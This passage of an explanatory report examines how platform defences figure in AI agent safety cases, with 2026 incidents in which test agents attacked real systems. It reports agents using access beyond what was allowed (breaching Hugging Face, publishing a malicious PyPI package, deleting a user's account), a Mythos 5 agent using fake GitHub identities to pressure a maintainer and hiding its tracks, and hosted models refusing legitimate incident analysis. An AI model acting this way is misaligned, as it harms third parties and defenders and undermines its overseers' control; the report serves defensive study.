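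The ruling is narrow. It does not require Amazon to admit Comet, and Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions under other laws. On 10 September the court rejected another request from Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, this time relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The dispute was still unresolved in early November.

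Amazon had started blocking Muse the evening before it filed that complaint, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' passwords, and that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant cannot see passwords, because it uses them from secure storage. In October Meta began signing some of Muse's requests, which partly answers the objection about identification but would also make Muse easier to block.

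Amazon's security reasons are hard to separate from its commercial ones. A company that stores many customers' passwords does create a risk. But Amazon designed its shop to get people to buy more than they came for, as Techdirt points out, and an agent sent to buy toilet paper buys only toilet paper. Amazon also evidently does not object to shopping agents in general, since its own Buy for Me feature buys other brands' products from their websites.

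### What platforms defend, and what they leave to others

Platforms defend themselves against fraud they would have to pay for, traffic that overloads their servers, and intermediaries that take away revenue or direct contact with customers. The public has an interest in stopping agents that are likely to do serious harm, no matter who suffers it. A defence built for a platform's own purposes may or may not serve that interest.

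Cloudflare's default block on agents, for example, applies to pages with advertisements. According to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* (2026), the block affects tools that consumers use to compare products but still admits search crawlers. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* sorts AI traffic into search, agents and training, and says site owners should expect visitors or other compensation in return for search access. These categories help publishers protect their income, but they do not separate dangerous agents from safe ones. Yelp's policy doesn't either, because paying for a licence does not make a developer's agent safer.

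A bank and its customers both benefit when the bank stops outside agents from moving money. An unwanted transfer harms the customer, and the bank may have to refund it or may lose the customer's trust. But the bank has less to gain from preventing the loss if the customer has to pay for it, and Barnum warned that customers who give agents their passwords may be liable for what the agents do.

Walmart's bot checks stopped Muse, a harmless Meta agent that the shop wanted to admit. Walmart is one of Meta's partners, and nobody had designed the checks to keep Muse out, according to InternetUA. Walmart has a good reason to fix this error because it loses sales, but a site that blocks a researcher's browser loses nothing, so it has little reason to notice. Researchers often overlook the problem too. Of 81 web-measurement papers that Gundelach and colleagues reviewed, 83% did not report how often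 sites blocked their browsers. Journalists, archives and price-comparison services also depend on automated access, according to a Techdirt article.

A platform may also have little reason to stop a harmful agent if other people bear most of the harm. In card testing, a fraudster tries stolen card numbers in small purchases to find which ones still work, then uses those elsewhere. Pogorelec lists card testing among the threats to payment pages. The shop where the cards are tested may lose only the goods and a fee, while the cardholder or the bank loses far more.

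A site's own cut-off for refusing visits can be much higher than the one that would be best overall. The shop in the earlier example loses $5 on a refused customer and $10 on a harmful visit, so it gains by refusing visits that are more than one-third likely to be harmful. Suppose a successful card test also costs the shop $10, but costs other people $490. The shop's cut-off stays at one-third, but it would fall to about 1% if the shop counted everyone's losses. The shop would therefore admit a visit with a 20% chance of being a card test, although refusing it would be better overall. Card companies could narrow this gap by making the shop pay more of the cost of fraud.

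A site has even less incentive to block an agent that only reads its pages. Suppose an agent copies names and job titles from a company's public staff page, and its user then sends scam emails to people at another company. The first company has served a few extra page views and may never hear about the fraud. A dozen requests would not trigger its rate limit, and it has no financial reason to buy a defence that would catch them.

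## Web application security against capable agents

A site's owner has more reason to protect the non-public parts of the site, such as customers' orders and payment systems, than its public pages. Once an agent gets into them, the damage it can do depends on how the owner has built and maintained the application.

### What each protection prevents

Authentication stops strangers from acting as a customer. After a login, the server normally gives the browser a credential, a secret string that replaces the password on later requests. Anyone who copies the credential can act as the customer until it expires. If a thief copies it at a random moment, a one-year credential works for another six months on average, and a 15-minute credential for another seven and a half minutes. A short lifetime prevents later reuse, but it may not stop an agent that already has a specific goal, because thirty steps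 at three seconds each take 90 seconds.

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its work requires. A program that resizes a shop's product photos needs the photos but not the customers' addresses, so an attacker who takes it over should get only photos. Segmentation applies the same idea to a network, for example by separating payment systems from office computers. ISACA's *AI driven ransomware fuels rise in new cyberthreat groups* recommends both measures for the AI agents that organisations run themselves.

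Platforms also must open files from strangers, such as a photo attached to a review. Isolation means processing these files in a separate environment with no valuable credentials and no access to the rest of the network, so a malicious file can do little harm outside it. According to the security software company Elastic, the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, spread from a system that processed uploaded datasets. Randolph Barr of Cequence Security told TechTarget that companies keep assuming their isolation works instead of checking it.

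A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach the application and blocks those that resemble known attacks. It can protect an online shop in the days between learning of a flaw and fixing it. But if the shop's code mistakenly lets any customer open any order, a request for someone else's order looks just like a request for one's own, and the firewall will probably let it through.

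Patching is the only one of these measures that removes a flaw from the software itself, but somebody has to know about the flaw first, and the owner has to install the patch.

Logging records who did what and when. Anomaly detection compares those records with normal use and raises an alarm when, say, a customer account that usually opens one order a month opens 400 in a minute. They can shorten an intrusion and show afterwards what the intruder reached, but neither prevents the first harmful step.

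An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. Staff need to know who may shut down the checkout, how to cancel every credential at once and how to restore data from a backup, and they need to have practised these steps. If an intruder needs two hours to reach the customer database, a team that notices after 20 minutes has 100 minutes left to prevent the theft. That is enough if the response takes an hour, but not if the team spends all 100 minutes looking for someone with the authority to close the site.

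### What agents change about an attack

On 24 November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. They said attackers combine software written to test defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The NCSC found that agents are faster and more exhaustive than human attackers who lack these tools, learn more quickly from failure, and are cheap to run in large numbers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

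An attacker may also need less skill. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave an agent only rudimentary instructions. The agent found and used a flaw within 90 minutes.

Cheaper attacks make smaller sites worth attacking. Suppose one attempt in a hundred on small shops succeeds. If an expert's time costs $500 per attempt, each break-in costs $50,000, which is more than most small shops' data would fetch. If an agent makes the same attempt for $5, each break-in costs $500. Small shops can no longer rely on being too small to interest a skilled attacker.

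Agents can also keep trying. If each attempt on a shop had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 92% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because they will all fail if the shop has no flaw the agent can find. Removing flaws therefore helps more against a persistent agent than measures that only make each attempt harder.

Faster attackers leave less time to install patches. A shop that updates its software once a month takes 15 days on average to fix a newly disclosed flaw. If attackers need 20 days to exploit the flaw, the shop is exposed for less than two days on average. If they need one day, its average exposure rises to 14 days. Kory Daniels of the security firm LevelBlue told TechTarget that the defenders' window has shrunk to minutes, but gave no measurements. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours and to put fewer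 systems on the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but considers it unlikely to change their goals. Correct permission rules also hold against a more capable model, which can only look for a mistake elsewhere.

Today's attack tools also try so many things in quick succession that defenders who keep and read their logs can easily detect them. The NCSC warns that this may change if the makers of future tools prioritise stealth. Other analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly build new software for each target, which makes them harder to recognise by their tools.

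### Success rates in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that the model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of that model, GPT-5.5 and a second range. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder range.

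| Range and month of report | Model | Successful runs | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Weak; no active defenders |
| The Last Ones, May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | Weak; no active defenders |
| The Last Ones, May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Weak; no active defenders |
| Cooling Tower, May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Weak; no active defenders |
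| Zero Energy, December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Strong, with automated protection; no active defenders |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | Strong, with automated protection; no active defenders |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Strong, with automated protection; no active defenders |

AISI also gives models shorter tasks that each test one skill. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI tracks the length of task that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with every eight months in its estimate three months earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends.

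AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cyber range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a weak path for the models to find, but AISI planted none in this one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

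Several things made the test easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the network had software monitoring each machine for malicious activity, but no security team and no human or AI response to intrusions. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and a built-in Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. However, AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

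For a website, the most important limitation may be a mistake in the range's set-up that let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. The result is therefore better evidence of what an agent can do inside a company's network than of whether it could get there through an online shop. AISI's earlier ranges also began after the attacker had gained access.

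### What defenders change

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tested the effect of an active defender, which AISI's ranges lack. They first ran an attacking agent alone on several simulated networks, then added a defending agent that secured the machines, watched for intruders and responded during the attack. Across the networks, the attacker's success ranged from 41% to 100% without a defender and from 0% to 55% with one.

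On a military-style network, the attacker took over all 16 machines when it was alone and none when it faced a defender. On a company network, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its speed but reduced the number of machines the attacker took over by only 45%.

The defender also had to be competent. A smaller model defending the company network detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 had, but it failed to replace credentials and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

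These results probably overstate the defenders' performance somewhat. On one of the test platforms, each session lasted only an hour, so a defender that delayed the attacker could score the same as one that stopped it. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops security AI, and others work for the company that supplied some of the networks. The attacking models date from April 2026 or earlier. AISI said in May that it was planning ranges with active defences, but Zero Energy still had nobody responding to attacks, so it does not show how GPT-6.2 Astra would perform against an alert security team.

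### Known weaknesses and unknown flaws

From the attacks they had seen by late November, the NCSC officials concluded that attackers had used no new weaknesses and that good security practice could have prevented nearly all the incidents. On this view, agents mainly harm organisations that have put off routine security work. Martin quotes their example of a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can find in minutes.

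But agents can find flaws that nobody knew about. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. According to Elastic, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment in the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, accepts that agents can identify new vulnerabilities, though it sees this as the continuation of a long trend rather than a sudden jump.

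The two sets of evidence concern different attackers. The NCSC described reported incidents, many involving cheap open models, while AISI tested some of the strongest models available, without the safeguards that public users face. An attacker who can get in through a forgotten key doesn't need to search for a new flaw, so the incidents of autumn 2026 may be a poor guide to what happens once organisations have fixed the easy weaknesses. Victims may also be slower to notice an intrusion through a flaw nobody knows about, which would keep such cases out of the NCSC's count.

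The NCSC's tone changed within a week. On 1 December it called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risk. AISI had warned in May that access to the most capable models, which developers still control, may spread over time. If it does, the statement that good practice prevents nearly everything could soon be out of date.

A shop cannot patch an unknown flaw, and a firewall may not recognise an attack that uses one. Least privilege and isolation can still limit what the intruder reaches, and logs may reveal unusual activity inside the network. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices and the models still took it over, so these measures may only delay an intruder. How much the delay helps depends on whether somebody is there to respond.

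### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same models. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating attacks, and automating the response.

Full access to the code and settings gives a platform's owner an advantage in looking for flaws. AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to search a test copy of their own research platform. AISI reports that they found and fixed several real problems, including a mistake in the cloud set-up that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. UK government teams did similar work on their own software. According to *When AI leaves the lab*, they got the best results by giving models narrow tasks within a fixed process and having a human expert check anything important. With a well-designed process, many of the leading models performed about equally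 well at scanning code. Some developers have given defenders a new model before releasing it more widely.

Triage means deciding which of many alerts deserve attention. Elastic, which sells triage software, says its own security team used AI agents to cut the time per alert from 30 minutes to under three. For a company with 1,000 alerts a day, that would reduce the work from 500 hours to 50, or from more than 60 analysts to about six. Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion through AI-assisted triage.

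Models are less reliable when they must find an attack in the logs by themselves. None of 11 models passed a benchmark from the security company Simbian (Security Today, 2026). The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found on average 46% of the evidence for each type of attack activity. The same model did much better as a defender in the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, where it could also secure the machines and act against the intruder. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that a platform may gain more from using AI to close security gaps than from using it only to watch for intruders.

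David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. One reason for the imbalance is that an attacker whose agent fails can start again for a few dollars, while a shop loses orders if its defending agent wrongly shuts down the checkout. The smaller model that locked itself out of the simulated network made this kind of mistake. Owners therefore have to restrict what a defending agent may do without approval, and each approval takes time.

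Finding flaws sooner also creates work for everyone who uses the software. NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026) told organisations to expect a flood of patches for problems that had built up over decades. Installing them in a hurry is risky. Johnson reports that widespread patching of flaws found with AI appears to have contributed to recent outages in the United States. A large platform can test a patch before installing it and keep staff ready to reverse it. A small shop with no technical staff mostly depends on its software supplier to install the patch automatically, and if the supplier does not, the discovery of the flaw may help attackers more than it helps the shop.

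## What happened when agents attacked real platforms in 2026

Between January and July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several real organisations during security tests. The testers had asked the agents to attack simulated targets, but the agents had or gained access to the public internet, and some attacked outside systems. The organisations had no warning and only their existing defences, so these unplanned cases are useful evidence of how well ordinary platforms' defences work against AI agents.

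In most of the tests, the agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret text on a machine it was supposed to break into. The agents attacked outside organisations' systems to pass the tests, and no human had told them to do so.

### Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

In the largest case, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the case with a researcher from Redwood Research. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and a smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

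The times below come from OpenAI's technical report and from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises an account that Hugging Face published on 27 July.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A production server discloses confidential settings to an agent |
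| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a worker, a program that processes uploaded datasets |
| 11 July, 19:53 | An agent has full control of a machine that runs such workers |
| 11 July, 22:43 | A stolen credential gives an agent administrator access to several clusters (groups of machines) |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after the security team cuts off network access |

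OpenAI says the agents went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. According to the times Hugging Face gives, the first administrator access took about six and a half hours. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The record starts on 9 July, before the agents reached its servers. It averages fewer than three actions a minute, and just over five a minute on the busiest day. The rate limit in the earlier example, one request per second, allows 60 requests a minute. The comparison is rough, because one action can involve many requests and some actions took place on other companies' systems. But the agents do not seem to have needed a high rate of activity.

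The agents also did not need a high success rate. Most of their actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but they could quickly replace a failed attempt and build on the few that worked.

### Credentials that worked and permissions that held

The 14 user credentials gave the agents a way past Hugging Face's login because they still worked. They were in a public dataset on Hugging Face and let anyone who had them upload files. In May, agents in an earlier, unrelated OpenAI test had found and used six other exposed Hugging Face credentials.

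Once inside, the agents found more credentials, and what they could do with each one depended on how narrowly its permissions were set. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained a temporary credential that belonged to a single machine. The agent could read that machine's details, but the system denied its requests to list more of the cluster and open the cluster's stored secrets.

The credential that gave administrator access at 22:43 belonged to a connector that several clusters shared. According to noze, a set-up error had placed the connector's account in the group with the highest privileges. Least privilege held for another of the company's credentials that weekend, but the agents tried so many paths that one such error was enough for them to gain administrator access.

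Some other limits held too. The agents submitted a draft change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but nobody merged it and it never reached a released product. They also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running without requiring a login. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised and that the isolation around the customer's application held.

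Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had accessed five datasets containing solutions to security tests. Its review found no changes to the models, datasets and software packages its customers use. The agents' aims may have limited the damage as much as the defences did. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An attacker with the same access who wanted to sell data or spread malware could probably have done far more harm.

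### Why the response took a weekend

AI-assisted triage caught the intrusion by linking signals from several security tools, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The tools had produced signals during the attack, but according to noze's summary of the later timeline, the system did not raise the signals' priority as it should have, so nobody saw the whole picture in time.

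The first breach came on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed the response. Shutting off the affected workers within six hours of the first command would have prevented the administrator access.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes an agent that rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path. Cutting off network access finally ended the intrusion, but by then the number of recorded actions had already fallen from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July.

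Much of that decline had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Redwood Research and METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified. The agents had also found little that helped them trick the test's scoring. The investigators do not know why so many runs ended then. If the runs had continued, the security team might have faced a much larger attack on Monday.

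The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say that any removals important to their conclusions are noted in it. They studied the attacking agents' behaviour rather than Hugging Face's defences, which have had no comparable outside review.

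### Hosted models that refused to analyse the attack

Hugging Face first tried to find out what the agents had done by using leading models hosted by other companies (Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze). This required giving the models large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

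Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Using this model on its own servers, the company finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. The analysis also helped it close the attackers' routes, because it had to find stolen credentials before it could knowingly cancel them. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face recovered after decoding the agents' messages.

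In this case a developer safeguard hindered a third-party defence. The earlier calculation with two layers of defence assumes that neither layer weakens the other. Hugging Face says that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and test, before an incident, a model they can run themselves.

### OpenAI's own alarms

OpenAI took longer than Hugging Face to recognise the attack. On 27 June, its monitoring flagged suspicious activity inside its research network. Staff traced this to a security test and advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alert followed on 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal service. OpenAI took that service offline, made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, four days before the breach at Hugging Face.

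When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff began to look in the right place only after another internal alert on 19 July.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the breach to OpenAI's agents on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. The platform's logs therefore helped identify the developer, but not until nine days after the first breach.

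OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate with hindsight, and staff had let the test continue after the June alert.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the PyPI package

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents. In each, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open.

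In one run, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. It was trying to attack the fictional company in its test, whose staff supposedly installed a package with the same name. To publish the package, it had to pass a series of ordinary sign-up checks.

PyPI's registration page had a bot check, which ultimately did not keep the model out. The model wrote in its reasoning that the check "smells like the REAL internet", but in the next step it concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

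Registration also required an email address, and to get one the model needed a phone number. It searched for a free phone number service but found none it could use, so it did not get past this check.

It then looked for money to buy a number. It tried to use credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency, but every attempt failed, so the need to pay also stopped it.

Finally, the model went back to looking for email providers and found a free, disposable one whose domain PyPI had not blocked. It used an address from that provider to register on PyPI and publish three versions of the package. PyPI relied on email providers for the phone check, so the check protected PyPI only if its block list covered every provider without one.

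The checks did take the model a lot of effort to get past. It settled on its plan within the first 70 of its 1,881 actions but didn't publish the package until around action 1,400. A human spammer might have given up. The delay could also have helped a defender, but only if somebody had been watching the run.

PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had installed and run it. In a follow-up assessment in September, Anthropic concluded that all 15 probably belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware.

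Even so, one of these scanners leaked credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. The scanner evidently had access to valuable credentials, which isolation is meant to prevent. Removing the package could not undo that theft. The model was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

### Three more Claude incidents

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It exploited basic weaknesses such as poor passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. It ended the attack after the company's server stopped responding.

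The company's user list contained addresses such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there ("ctf" stands for "capture the flag", the name of this kind of test). A routine look at new accounts might have revealed them.

Anthropic later replayed parts of this run with small changes. When researchers added a notice from the company's system saying that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model touched the site fell from about 69% to 23%, and the share in which it did more than read fell from about 21% to 2%. A platform can easily display such a notice, but, like robots.txt, it works only if the model obeys it.

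In another incident, an internal research model lost contact with its assigned target and scanned roughly 9,000 others. It found one company with well-known weaknesses, including a page that exposed credentials, and broke in. The other targets were not necessarily secure, since the model may not have tried hard to enter them. But even a high average standard of security would not have prevented a break-in somewhere. If 99.9% of sites could withstand such an attack, an agent that tried 9,000 would find about nine that could not.

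The research model stopped by itself after its reasoning identified the victim as a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so the company was probably lucky that the attack ended when it did.

Anthropic identified the first three incidents on 24 July and began trying to notify the affected organisations on 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incident happened in April, so an organisation could have gone more than two months without knowing that an agent had been inside its systems.

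In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It then entered a third party's machine, found a password in a file and used it to gain administrator access. It changed settings to make access easier and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its allowance of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

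Anthropic's first search missed this case. Staff discovered it in August while collecting records for METR, which has agreed to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases of similar severity.

A similar incident occurred in a test of OpenAI's models by the security company Irregular, which had also built the tests in Anthropic's four incidents. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models mistakenly had internet access and broke into a real website with the same name as their fictional target. Irregular discovered the break-in, and OpenAI disclosed it on 4 August. TechTarget lists Meta among the companies that disclosed such cases that summer.

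### Fake identities on GitHub

The UK's AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models, and deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The project's maintainer decides which changes to accept, so the agent created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. GitHub's sign-up checks did not prevent this, and the agent also got round some of GitHub's network restrictions.

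People stopped the attack. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the proposed change contained malware. The agent tried to discredit Demir from a second fake account and edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer still refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no harm.

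AISI's security team noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended all the runs within about an hour. The agent could still respond to the student, so the warning must have come before the shutdown. This means that an outsider who read the code carefully recognised the attack before the testers contained it.

GitHub learned of the activity from AISI, confirmed that it had broken its terms of service and helped remove what the agents had left behind. The clean-up mattered because an attacker who finds a working account from an earlier attack may not need to sign up for one. One agent had left public instructions for using its accounts, and later agents had found and used them.

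AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The maintainer might have accepted the change if they had been busier or if nobody else had been watching the project.

### How long detection took

The table separates the people whose systems the agents attacked from the people running the tests. The security vendor whose database Mythos 5 entered through the PyPI package is also one of the three organisations in the third row.

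| Case | Detection on the affected side | Detection by the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | By 13 July, within about two and a half days | 20 July, nine days after the first breach |
| PyPI package | Automatic removal after about an hour | 24 July, in a review of past runs |
| Three organisations that Claude models entered, April or later | Two had noticed nothing when Anthropic reached them | 24 July, up to nearly four months later |
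| Fourth Claude incident, January | Anthropic notified the victim | August, about seven months later |
| Open-source project on GitHub, 25–28 July | A student's warning, before the runs ended | 28 July, within about three days |

These times cannot be used to calculate a detection rate, because the cases were discovered in different ways. Hugging Face found an intruder on its own systems, Anthropic searched its old records, and AISI's network monitoring raised an alarm. Nobody knows how many other sites the agents tried and failed to enter. Those attempts would count as successes for the defenders, but they may have left nothing for investigators to find.

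The models also ran without the safeguards that ordinary users face. OpenAI and AISI had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks. Anthropic's models had their usual safety training but not the classifiers and monitoring used in its released products. All the agents had been told to attack something, rather than to do an ordinary task such as buying shoes.

Both developers later tested what their normal safeguards would have done. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that running its models with its coding product's instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the test by a factor of more than 100. These are the developers' own results, and they concern hosted products rather than models that people run themselves.

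The incidents therefore show how platforms coped when no developer safeguard had filtered the attacks first. Agents that get past such safeguards may behave differently, which affects whether a release decision can rely on the platforms. The table also cannot include break-ins that neither the victim nor the agent's operator has noticed. The January case went unreported for seven months even though Anthropic had the complete record.

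## How a third party's defence fits into a safety case

If a developer wants to rely on platforms' defences, its safety case must state that openly so that others can check it. The case makes a claim about how safe the system is in a stated setting, which covers where it will run, who will use it and for how long. Evidence, such as test results and expert judgement, supports the claim, and an argument explains why the evidence is good enough.

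Suppose a developer plans to release a shopping agent and claims that it will add no more than $50,000 to the fraud losses of 50 partner shops over the next six months. The developer's evidence is a test in which one shop's login check stopped 90% of fraudulent attempts. This result does little to support the claim unless the developer also explains why the other 49 shops would do as well and why the check will still work in six months.

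### Where a platform fits among the types of argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments a developer can make into four types. They wrote about catastrophes rather than shop fraud, and illustrated the types with a robber who might steal a diamond.

In an inability argument, the robber is an infant, who could not steal the diamond in any realistic setting. In a control argument, the robber is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could steal the diamond but does not. In a deference argument, the head of a security company vouches that the diamond is safe. For AI, that role would be filled by another AI system with proven good judgement.

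A shop's login check is more like a locked display case that the diamond's owner has bought. It makes the diamond hard to take even if the robber is able, free and willing to steal. Control is the closest of the four types of argument, because it also depends on the AI's surroundings. But the 2024 framework describes control measures as "put in place by the developer", and it expects the developer to have a red team look for ways around them. A developer can do that with its own monitoring, but it needs the shop's permission to attack the shop's login.

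A platform's defence could also enter the framework as an assumption about the setting, which the developer justifies before analysing the model. One such assumption is that companies with special access will follow the terms of service. The developer could justify in the same way an assumption that the partner shops will keep their $200 limit on unconfirmed payments, since this concerns only what the shops do. But whether the shops' login checks will stop this agent also depends on the agent's abilities, so the developer would have to test that claim with the model.

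### Success, damage and detection

Risk models show more precisely what a platform can change. For each way of causing harm, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same formula, but split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. They argue that a model's benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to risk, because harm also depends on the target and the path to it. This dependence is the basic reason to include platforms in the calculation.

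Suppose agents try to steal from customers' accounts 1,000 times a year. The table shows how three defences would change the expected loss. All the numbers are invented.

| Defence | Probability of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| A login check stops half of the attempts that would have succeeded | 1% | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| A spending cap limits each theft to $1,000 | 2% | $1,000 | $20,000 |
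| Staff detect and fully reverse 60% of thefts | 2% | $2,000 on average | $40,000 |

With all three defences, the expected harm would be $4,000, provided that each works as well alongside the others as it does alone. Detection can also reduce the number of later attempts if the shop closes the account or reports the agent to its developer.

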